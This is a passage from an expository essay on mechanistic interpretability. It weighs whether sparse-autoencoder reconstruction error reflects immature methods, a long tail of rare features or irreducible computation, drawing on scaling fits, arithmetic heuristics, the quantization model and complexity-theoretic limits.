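Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, made the best-known case for this view in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). His team had trained an SAE, probably its largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, that found 13 million features. Some stood for San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about which streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as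 the dictionary found, or more than a billion. These places also come up less often in text than their neighborhoods do, so a dictionary is less likely to find their features.

Other examples support this view. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Claude also had information about Olah, though the dictionaries were far from having a feature for him. Olah suggested that networks may have features for memorized text too, and that these features could be very numerous and almost never active.

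He compared dictionary learning to a telescope. Early dictionaries showed only the most common features, as a weak telescope shows only the brightest stars, and better dictionaries show rarer ones. Without a breakthrough, features below some level of rarity may stay invisible. He called these features dark matter, after the matter that astronomers can't observe directly but whose influence they can detect. Researchers later used the same term for an SAE's whole reconstruction error. That error also includes shrinkage and other faults of the method, so its size doesn't measure how many rare features a dictionary has missed.

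Anthropic asked readers to treat the note like thoughts shared at a lab meeting, and one step in it is doubtful. A model could represent a coffee shop without having a feature for it, by combining features for coffee, the neighborhood and parts of the name. But it would still have to store facts about the shop in its weights, because nothing about coffee or the neighborhood implies that a particular shop stands on a particular corner. The long tail may therefore be real even if the model's activations contain far fewer than a billion features.

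### Missing 99% of the features

How much a dictionary loses by missing rare features depends on how quickly features become rarer. As an illustration, suppose the model has $N$ = 1.3 billion features, and the dictionary has found the $n$ = 13 million most common. Suppose also that the $r$-th most common feature fires in proportion to $1/r$, roughly the pattern that word frequencies follow. The share of all firings that the dictionary misses is then

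$$1 - \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} 1/r} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{\ln n + 0.577}{\ln N + 0.577} \;=\; 1 - \frac{16.96}{21.56} \;\approx\; 21\% .$$

The dictionary misses 99% of the features but only 21% of the firings. A dictionary ten times larger, with 130 million features, would capture another 11% of the firings, and capturing the last 11% would require ten times as many features again.

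The result changes dramatically if the frequencies fall in proportion to $1/r^s$ for some other exponent $s$:

| Exponent $s$ | Features missed | Firings missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99% | 0.02% |
| 1.25 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 99% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 99% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 90% |

With a steep tail, the missing features hardly matter in total. With a flat one, they account for most of what the model represents.

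Nobody knows the true exponent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured how often latents fired in two of the Gemma Scope dictionaries and found exponents of 0.74 and 0.57. In the illustration above, these exponents would mean missing 70% or 86% of the firings. But they were measured only between the 100th and the 10,000th most common latent, and applying them to a billion features is a large extrapolation. Latents also may not correspond one to one with features.

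This uncertainty makes the view hard to test by the size of the residue alone. If every firing contributed equally to the variance, an exponent of 0.93 would leave 35% unexplained, which matches the largest unexplained share among Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Other exponents could produce almost any other figure.

### Common features first

There is better evidence that dictionaries find features roughly in order of frequency. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath explain why they should, assuming each feature is either on or off and a single latent can reconstruct it. Each latent then reduces the average error in proportion to how often its feature fires, so the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most common features. They note that this matches what Anthropic saw in its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

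The same thing happens with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on bird photographs learned no latent for purple underparts, because very few birds in the collection had them.

However, a dictionary could also miss rare features because it uses too many latents to tile common, curved ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath simulated a dictionary with 100 million latents in which the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple. The dictionary found only 3 million features, and the curved one took nearly all the remaining latents. If real dictionaries behave this way, they miss rare features because of a fault in the method, as the first view holds.

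They could not determine whether real SAEs do this. Their best evidence against it comes from artificial features that varied in strength as well as position, which is probably more realistic. The SAEs stopped adding latents to these features after about two per dimension.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

A model has to learn street corners one at a time, so a long list of them is no surprise. Arithmetic is a more interesting test because a short procedure for it exists. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in Llama3-8B and three other language models. They used prompts such as "226 - 68 =", with each number small enough to be a single token.

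Nikankin and colleagues first found a circuit that recovered 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough for any one operation. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Each rule makes 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the model's answer. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

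To test the idea, they defined a set of rule types and matched each neuron to them. A neuron matched a rule if there was enough overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts the rule picked out. They could classify 91% of the important neurons, and saw no clear pattern in the rest. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the problems that type applied to, and fell less on other problems.

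But knowing the rules is not enough to predict which problems the model will get wrong. On average, more of the classified neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they raised the correct answer's logit slightly less. An explanation that listed every rule but not its exact strength would therefore miss the cause of many errors.

Later studies disagree about whether the list can be summarized more briefly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests, based on a small, preliminary look at individual neurons, that the heuristic neurons may belong to circuits that handle each digit separately. If so, hundreds of rules might reduce to three procedures, one each for the units, tens and hundreds digits.

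*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) offers contrary evidence. In a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, a linear probe could read the last digit of each number being added but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. The study concludes that training can give a model useful structure for the numbers it has seen without giving it a rule that extends to larger ones.

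The rules seem more general than memorized answers. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), neurons in three Llama models mostly kept the same roles whether a problem appeared in symbols, words or code. Agreement was lower for division and under stricter definitions of a role. All this evidence comes from models that answered in a single step and had at most 70 billion parameters, and most were far smaller. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

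### The quantization model

If models handle even arithmetic with many narrow rules, the rest of what they know might have the same form. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. A quantum could be a fact, a skill or a small algorithm. They assume that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the usefulness of the $k$-th quantum is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

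Now suppose a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, and each missing one costs the same amount of loss whenever a prediction needs it. Its avoidable loss is proportional to how often it needs a missing quantum:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha} .$$

This is a power law, the smooth curve that researchers see when they train increasingly large models. For the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha$ as 0.083. At that value, halving the avoidable loss would take $2^{1/0.083}$, or about 4,200, times as many quanta. A model that is only somewhat better at predicting text could therefore contain far more to explain.

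They first tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks, some much more common than others. In each task, a network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. It learned each task suddenly, starting with the common ones, but its average loss fell smoothly.

For real text, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by gradient, which shows how each weight would have to change to improve a prediction. Many groups had a clear theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, while the value predicted from the model's scaling was 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two are compatible, but the difference matters because, in the earlier illustration, an exponent of 1.24 means missing about 1% of the firings and 1.08 means missing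 nearly 10%.

The strongest newer evidence is from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A token's loss typically stayed level, dropped over a short period and then leveled off again. The drop came at a similar time for a given token in runs with different random seeds. A few tokens took far longer to learn than most, and the spread of learning times across tokens was enough to reproduce the shape of the overall loss curve.

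These results fit a long tail well, but they don't show that each step is a separate piece of knowledge. One new skill could improve thousands of tokens at once. The researchers also described each token's history with a curve that allows only one step, so several smaller steps could look like one. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as many quanta contributing to one prediction. They admit that learning might instead be gradual and not made up of separate pieces.

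Another possible problem is that the quanta depend on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model is good at predicting how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model largely ignores how skills build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If skills do build on one another, an explanation could describe each component once and reuse that description, which would make it shorter than a list of independent items.

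### The detail of the world

Michaud and colleagues conclude that if their hypothesis is right, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta", which researchers could perhaps translate into something like computer code. But the code might be very long. Suppose a model has 1.3 billion features and each needs a ten-word label. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 430 years to read the labels, and would learn nothing from them about how the features interact.

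A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao's case for trying to understand networks completely, argues that this length is unavoidable because "reality is very detailed, AIs inherit a lot of that detail", and no human could contain all of it. Even a perfect method would not remove this detail, because it comes from the world the model has learned about. This is a weaker claim than computational irreducibility, since each part of the explanation can still be clear and simple, like an entry in an encyclopedia, even though no single page could replace the whole.

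People use encyclopedias by looking up what they need. The commenter considers a similar case, in which a person only has to answer specific questions about a network and has plenty of time for each. But to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to check all the network's details, because hidden structure elsewhere could make the answer wrong. Good heuristic arguments might be enough for a less certain answer, but the commenter has become less optimistic about them because of complications such as self-repair.

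Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might be able to explain a network on each small region of its possible inputs, yet have no single explanation that holds for all the regions. This would be another form of the long tail. The bag of heuristics is a mild example, since nearly half of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

### Ignoring, searching or delegating the tail

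Olah says rare features are less important because they are uncommon. In the $1/r$ illustration, an average missing feature fires about 1/365 as often as an average one in the dictionary. This is a good reason to leave any particular rare feature until later, but a much weaker reason to ignore all of them together, because their combined share of the activity could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of it. A feature that is rare overall can also be decisive on the few prompts where it is active.

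Some form of dictionary learning might also find rare features orders of magnitude more efficiently. Olah called this a critical open question, and he thought such a gain was possible but very uncertain.

In the meantime, researchers can train dictionaries on narrower text, where a feature that is rare overall may be common. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized SAEs for rare concepts in a particular field, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* includes a similar suggestion. By one estimate discussed there, capturing a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary of about a billion latents. But a commenter points out that an SAE finds the features of whatever data it is trained on, and mentions training one only on chess. This weakens the claim that rare features are out of reach, although researchers still have to know which subject to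 look at. They also can't easily tell how many features a specialized dictionary has missed, except on synthetic data, where they know the complete list.

Finally, AI systems could read the list. Another comment on Gao's post suggests that automation might make complete understanding feasible, perhaps with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labor. AI agents already write and test descriptions of individual neurons, and thousands of them working in parallel could manage 430 years of reading. They could also search a whole dictionary for hidden structure that would invalidate an answer, which no person could do.

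Relying on AI readers would change what "understanding" means, however. The commenter who pointed out how detailed the world is had in mind a human who could answer questions without delegating them to another system. A person who relies on AI readers can use the explanation without grasping it, and has to trust their account of it. The readers would also be limited to what the dictionary contains, so they would miss features too rare to be included in it.

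## The view that part of a network has no shorter explanation

The third view of the residue is that part of a network's computation is irreducible, with no underlying list of easily understood entries, not even a very long one like the list of coffee shops and street corners. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argued for this view by training systems so simple that he could draw every step they took.

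### Wolfram's minimal models

Wolfram began with an ordinary neural network of about 100 parameters, trained to reproduce a function that jumps between fixed values. He then simplified it step by step until he had what he calls a rule array.

A rule array is a grid of black and white cells. The first row is the input, and a rule sets the color of each later cell based on a few neighboring cells in the row above. Training determines which of two rules, such as the logical operations AND and XOR, applies at each position. These choices correspond to a neural network's weights.

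Wolfram trained each array by repeatedly switching the rule at one random position and keeping the change unless it made the result worse. In one task, a pattern that started from a single black cell had to die out after exactly 30 steps. One run tried 1,705 changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array. In another, the array had to reproduce the jumping function, where the input is the position of a black cell in the first row and the output is its position in the last row. The array came close after 50,000 attempted changes.

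The arrays performed their tasks, but Wolfram could find no mechanism in most of them. Different runs produced different solutions to the same task. He concluded that the solutions "happen to work". He suggested that training is like building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, instead of making bricks that fit together. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available.

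He does expect some explanations to succeed. He argues that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where a shortcut exists. For example, nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole follows simple laws. The smooth curves of loss during training may be similar. But he doubts that such pockets will help explain how a network processes information, and he expects no general narrative explanation of what it does. He also thinks that restricting training to understandable solutions would make machine learning much less powerful.

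### From messy solutions to irreducible ones

Wolfram's pictures show that training can find solutions that are very hard to read, but they don't rule out a shorter explanation of those solutions. He says we can "expect" the processes to be irreducible, but he doesn't prove it for any trained array.

Some of his arrays compute something very simple. One of his targets, rule 254, takes three yes-or-no inputs and gives "yes" if at least one is "yes". The trained array was larger than the smallest one that works, but anyone can predict its output without running it, so its outcome is reducible. However, the steps it takes to reach that output seem to lack a short description.

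A network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs is a better candidate for having no shorter explanation. Wolfram tested the array trained on the jumping function with every possible first row, including rows with several black cells, which he had not used in training. A small change to a row could change the outcome, and he found no simple description of which rows produced which outcomes.

The training method also affects how messy the solutions are. For one version of the survival task, Wolfram could construct a simple solution by placing the second rule at a single well-chosen position, but random changes usually didn't find it. When he started from a uniform array, tested every possible change and always made the best one, he got a slow but "mechanical" solution. The same method got stuck on the jumping function. Developers train language models by gradient descent, which also follows the steepest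 improvement, so results from random changes may not apply to them.

He could also design arrays that he understood, by writing a function as a formula and translating the formula into rules. These were considerably larger than the arrays that training found. Weight-sparse transformers are also easier to understand but less efficient. These results are good evidence that making a system easier to understand can make it larger or less efficient, but weaker evidence that a clear account doesn't exist.

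Trained networks may also be more ordered than the image of the stone wall suggests. *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) finds that applying simple logical rules repeatedly in a fully connected system produces an exponential bias towards simple output functions. A simple function can still have a messy implementation, as the array for rule 254 shows, but this bias makes it less likely that trained networks are a random sample of all possible complexity.

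Another reason comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose no-coincidence principle is the subject of the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). Mathematicians believe every digit appears equally often in π, although nobody has proved it, because a deviation for no reason would be an outrageous coincidence. Similar reasoning applies to networks. An array might pass a few training examples by luck, but a language model that answers millions of new questions well can't happen to be right on each one separately. Its answers must have something in common that explains their success, though a description of it could be very long. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) studies randomly initialized networks as a test case for a formal version of the principle.

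### The Complexity Gap Theorem

A different argument for a limit concerns the length of descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, written $K(f)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as $f$ on every input. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function $f$ and an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that approximates it. The Complexity Gap Theorem is that if

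$$K(g) < K(f) - c ,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the choice of programming language, then $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for at least one input $x$.

Suppose $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input. Then they would be the same function, and the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. So $K(f)$ could be no larger than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. If $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest exact description of $f$, then any shorter description is inexact. This is true of every function, including ones that nobody finds mysterious.

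The limit also depends on the length of the model's shortest description, which may be much smaller than the model. A network with billions of weights that gave the same answer to every question would have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, $K(f)$. Rao acknowledges that no general procedure can calculate $K(f)$, so researchers usually can't tell whether an explanation is short enough for the theorem to apply.

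Rao also gives a lower bound on the worst error, but this bound is only the smallest possible difference between two outputs. That means one wrong answer for a model that answers yes or no, but the difference could be too small to matter for a model that outputs probabilities.

### A simple rule with random exceptions

An invented example shows how little the theorem implies about the size of a residue. A model reads strings of 20 bits and answers "yes" if the last bit is 1. There are 1,048,576 such strings, and on 1,000 of them, picked at random, the model gives the opposite answer. The rule might take 100 bits to write as a program. Specifying the exceptions takes about

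$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}048{,}576}{1{,}000} \approx 11{,}470 \text{ bits},$$

and a typical random list has no description much shorter than that. The rule alone is less than 1% as long as the full description, but it gives the right answer for 99.9% of the strings.

Now suppose that the model's answer to every string is random. Its full description takes about a million bits, and the same 100-bit rule is right only about half the time. The theorem implies the same thing about both models, that the rule fails on at least one string, so it can't be used to tell a nearly perfect explanation from a useless one.

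It also does not identify which strings are exceptions. They might be 1,000 strings that no user will ever enter, or 1,000 passwords that switch off the model's safeguards.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a more informative way to count. They add the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behavior:

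$$\text{total description} = \text{explanation} + \text{corrections} .$$

The full description of the first model takes 100 bits plus 11,470 bits for the exceptions. The exceptions are 0.1% of the behavior but 99% of the description. A residue can therefore be tiny on the scales researchers usually report and still make up nearly all of an exact account.

The theorem is even less relevant to the reconstruction errors of dictionaries. An SAE approximates the function that maps each activation to itself, and a program that returns its input is about as short as a program can be. The SAE has error because it must rebuild the activation from a few latents, a requirement that the theorem doesn't cover.

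A transcoder has a harder target, but it may be longer than the model it explains. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoders for Qwen3-8B have about 1.2 million latents. Each latent needs at least one input vector and one output vector, each with 4,096 numbers, so the transcoders contain at least about 10 billion numbers, compared with about 8 billion in the whole model. The theorem doesn't rule out a perfect explanation of that length, but these transcoders still left 27% of the variance unexplained.

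Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a stronger result that takes the model's performance into account. Let $X$ be a question, $Y$ the correct answer, and $Q(Y \mid X)$ the probability that the model gives to it. Ignoring small terms, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[\text{length of explanation}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)] ,$$

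where $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question. The reason is that a complete explanation lets a reader calculate the model's probabilities, and a code based on those probabilities needs only about $-\log Q(Y \mid X)$ bits to pick out the answer. Together, the explanation and the code describe the answer, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description. If answers are complex and the model predicts them well, complete explanations must be long.

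A program can always print the answer, so $C(Y \mid X)$ is never much more than the answer's length. For a one-page answer, the inequality therefore can't require an explanation much longer than a page. Treating a huge batch of questions as a single input could give a stronger bound, but Suzuki and Wang see little hope of calculating the complexity in practice. Their result also covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave partly faithful ones to future work. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use, which is sensible whichever view of the residue is right.

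### Cheng's argument from expert systems

A bolder claim appeared in March 2026. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, compares language models with expert systems, the programs of the 1980s in which engineers wrote down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
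2. Then some set of human-readable rules would describe its behavior on every input.
3. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So no set of rules can cover everything a language model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

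The move from step 3 to step 4 is the weak point, because "expert system" changes meaning. In step 3 it means any set of readable rules, however long, but in step 4 it means the systems people built, mostly by interviewing experts. Those systems failed because nobody managed to write the right rules, which doesn't show that no such rules exist. Cheng even grants that a sufficiently thick manual could "in theory" list every case.

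A network can be explainable and still be powerful. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks built by hand to simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Every weight has a known function, yet in principle such networks can carry out any computation that a computer can. Trained networks can still be hard to explain, because training can reorder, rescale and mix the neurons. The paper treats the number of possible orderings as a fundamental limit on interpretability. That seems too strong, because reordering neurons doesn't change what they do, and researchers need to explain only the order they find.

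Cheng's second argument uses a story about a butcher from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy. The butcher's best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the force he applies, the gap between the bones and many other things, all of which affect one another continuously. According to Cheng, no list of separate rules, however long, can capture such knowledge. But a short equation can describe quantities that change continuously and depend on one another, as equations in physics do.

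A neural network on a computer isn't truly continuous, either. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that its numbers have finite precision, so it has a finite number of possible states and a complete description must exist. That description may still be too long for any feasible science. With $N$ possible states, there are $2^N$ possible properties a state could have. This obstacle is serious, but it comes from the description's length, so it is closer to the long-tail view than to Cheng's.

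Even if the first argument worked, it would show only that rules miss something a language model can do, not that they miss everything valuable. Researchers have already found parts of the mechanisms Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to select a rhyming word in advance and to determine whether it has enough information to answer a question. These explanations are incomplete, but the abilities they describe are well beyond those of the expert systems of the 1980s.

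Cheng also doubts that AI systems could provide the missing explanations, partly because of Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can't prove every truth about arithmetic. But that theorem is about proof and doesn't prevent a machine from describing itself. Some programs, for example, print their own complete code. This doesn't show whether a person could understand an AI system's description of itself.

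### Four meanings of "irreducible"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for four different things:

| What "irreducible" means | Example | What a measured residue could show |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Accidental interference between overlapping features | Some evidence, if nothing predicts the residue and removing it does no harm |
| Detail that people can inspect but not compress | The list of 1,000 random exceptions | That the list is long, but not that a shorter version is impossible |
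| Computation with no predictive shortcut | A simple rule whose millionth step takes a million steps to find | Nothing by itself |
| Error that one method cannot remove | A curved feature that an SAE approximates with too few straight directions | Direct evidence, if the error stops falling as the dictionary grows |

Noise here means variation that, as Redwood's researchers argued, an explanation of the network's performance can leave out. It isn't usually random, because a trained network normally produces the same activations every time it is given the same input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a similar point when it endorses the idea that researchers can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". At the highest precision, an explanation would describe a lot of noise along with the useful structure.

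Incompressible detail and computation without a shortcut are almost opposites. The list of exceptions is long but quick to use, since a reader only has to look up the string. A computation without a shortcut can have a very short description but take a long time to run. For example, Wolfram's rule 30, which updates a row of cells, takes only eight bits to specify, but nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting its pattern. Its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, so the Complexity Gap Theorem places almost no limit on explaining it.

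The same is true of Wolfram's trained arrays. A short program with the task, the training procedure and the starting number for the random choices would reproduce a messy array exactly, without helping anyone understand it. Gauderis and colleagues recognize this problem. Standard measures of complexity assume an observer with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human reader. To show that a network is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, someone would need evidence about computing time, such as a proof that no program can produce the same results much faster.

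The residue a method leaves unexplained is mainly evidence of that method's limits. Gao and colleagues' "irreducible loss" for SAEs, for example, is irreducible only relative to SAEs. Even a residue that resists several methods might have a short description that none of them can express, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

### Full access and explanatory optimism

Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher who doubted Cammarata's claims about neurons, thinks pessimists give up too early. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he describes neural networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He argues that understanding them should be much easier than understanding living things, a task that doesn't discourage biologists.

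Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. Biologists have nothing like this access. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who write that networks "aren't built; they're grown", would dispute the idea that people designed these systems, because training produces the structure that needs explaining.

Full access makes explanations much easier to test, but it doesn't guarantee that a short one exists. Wolfram's rule arrays are also closed and deterministic, and he could see every cell. He agrees that anyone can trace every step of such a computation, but he claims there is no explanation beyond the trace. Potts's comparison is a good reason to keep looking, though he accepts that current approaches may fail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, is similarly hopeful, describing incomplete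 explanations and poor scaling to large models as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this hope into a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. Under the strong form, people could understand everything important to the behavior of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, if that knowledge belongs to a suitable complexity class. Under the weak form, they could understand most of the important behavior. People might need plenty of time, good explanations and tools to extend their memory. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which play a role in the computation but can't be translated into human terms.

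Researchers looking for shorter explanations have a reason to expect some success. A network that works on new inputs must have learned regularities in its training data, and regularities can be described more briefly than a list of cases. But they also point out that compression doesn't guarantee understanding, since a zip file is smaller than the original document but much harder to read.

Their analogy with computers is less persuasive. They suggest that because any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can understand any other. But simulation only requires following each step. In the situation Wolfram describes, a person with enough paper and time could work through a language model's calculations by hand and still have no idea why it gave its answer.

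Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for the conjecture, and they leave others to define its key terms, including the class of complexity. They do say that interpretability depends on at least the weak form. Both they and Wolfram expect parts of a network to have understandable explanations, and their main disagreement is about whether those parts include most of what matters.

Gauderis and colleagues, who include Ayonrinde, suggest how optimism might fail in practice. They propose searching for ways to rewrite a network as simpler parts without changing what it does, using a measure of simplicity that matches what people find easy to interpret. If the parts have no simpler interpretation, the search will find no improvement, and the researchers would take that as a sign that optimism is wrong for that network. However, a search can also fail because it didn't try the right rewrites or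 used a poor measure of simplicity.

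## Whether the error has a floor, and what it contains

Under the three views, a dictionary's error should behave differently as the dictionary grows. If current methods are immature, the error may level off for one kind of SAE, but a better kind should get below that level. If the network holds a long tail of real features, the error should keep falling, though ever more slowly, and the remainder should consist of features the dictionary has not yet captured. If part of the network has no description shorter than itself, some error should remain whatever method is used. A floor found only with SAEs would therefore be only weak evidence for this last view.

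### The constant in the scaling curves

As an SAE gets wider, its error usually falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in latents removes about the same percentage of the error. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and GPT-2 small and found that the curve flattens. A power law plus a constant fitted substantially better:

$$\text{FVU}(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha} + c .$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents, and $c$ is the error that would remain no matter how large $n$ became. The researchers had not expected such a constant. A language model's loss has one because text is partly unpredictable, but a large enough SAE can reconstruct any activation.

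For GPT-4, they fitted a single formula to the width and the number of active latents, $k$. Its constant is

$$c(k) = \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k) ,$$

which is 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. With 32 active latents and a dictionary of 16 million, the formula gives a total error of 30%, and two thirds of that is already the constant.

Gao and colleagues report that a separate fit, of error against training compute, gave a constant of only 9%. With unlimited compute, researchers could make a dictionary as wide as they liked and train it fully, so the two curves should approach the same limit. But the formula for width gives a constant of at least 15% for every $k$ up to 512, so at least one of the two constants can't be the true limit.

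Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest that activations mix components with more and less structure, perhaps including some pure noise. They trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random Gaussian vectors, the same size as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real activations. Ignoring any constant term, ten times as many latents would therefore remove 9% of the error on noise and 45% of the error on the activations. A noise component would shrink so slowly that it would look like a floor on a graph covering a few orders of magnitude.

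Even with noise, however, the error has no strict floor. A dictionary using one latent at a time could halve the squared error on 768-dimensional noise, but it would need more than $10^{100}$ latents. So some error can be impossible to remove with any dictionary we could build, even though a large enough dictionary would mathematically remove it. The experiment shows that noise could produce a bend like the one in the curves, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise.

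### A 19% floor, and a curve without one

Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, with about 60 active latents per token, they got

$$\text{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317} .$$

This gives an error of 0.31 with 16 thousand latents, 0.22 with 1 million and 0.19 with 1 billion. The error falls by 0.09 with the first 60-fold increase in latents, but only by 0.03 with the next thousandfold increase.

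At 60 active latents, the GPT-4 formula has a constant of 0.189, almost the same as Gemma's. This is probably a coincidence, because the models, the types of SAE and the way the activations were prepared all differ, and the error falls much faster with width for Gemma.

The widest dictionary in the Gemma fit has about a million latents, so the billion-latent figure and the constant itself are extrapolations. Here is a formula invented for comparison, which has no constant:

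$$\text{FVU}(n) = 0.372\, n^{-0.04} + 12.8\, n^{-0.555} .$$

The new formula's first term falls at the rate that Gao and colleagues measured for noise. The two formulas agree to within about 0.001 at every doubling from 16 thousand latents to 1 million. At a billion latents, the old formula gives 0.19, while the new one gives 0.16 and keeps falling towards zero. The data are therefore consistent with either a floor at 0.19 or a slow decline.

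The widest dictionaries may also be undertrained. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, point out that Google trained the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs on 4 billion tokens and the million-latent ones on 16 billion. By the rule that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, the million-latent ones would need about 60 billion. Undertraining the widest dictionaries flattens the curve and can raise the fitted constant.

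Zaher and colleagues tested the formula with a constant against others, including a sum of two power laws like the one above. The formula with the constant scored best at five of six layers on a standard criterion for comparing models. But that criterion penalizes extra parameters, so a formula with more of them can score worse even if it fits the data equally well. The criterion also can't correct for the training schedule.

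### Predicting the error from the activation

The contents of the error may be more informative than its size. Engels and colleagues studied the error vectors of 329 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear predictors on 150,000 of about 247,000 recorded activations and tested the predictors on the rest.

They first tried to predict the squared length of the error from the activation:

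$$\lVert e \rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x .$$

One fixed vector $a$ usually explained 70% to 95% of the variation in error size, but less in the first and last few layers. Except in the earliest layers, the activation predicted error size much better than the token's identity, the activation's length or the language model's loss did.

To see why this could work, suppose the error consists of missing features at right angles to one another, each either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. Each missing feature that is on adds $s_i^2$ to the squared length of the error. If $a$ is the sum of the missing features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, then $a \cdot x$ gives the same total. Real features vary in strength and overlap, so the match would be only approximate. Still, the result is what one would expect if much of the error consisted of ordinary features that the SAE had not learned.

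Next they predicted the whole error vector, using a matrix $B$:

$$e \approx Bx .$$

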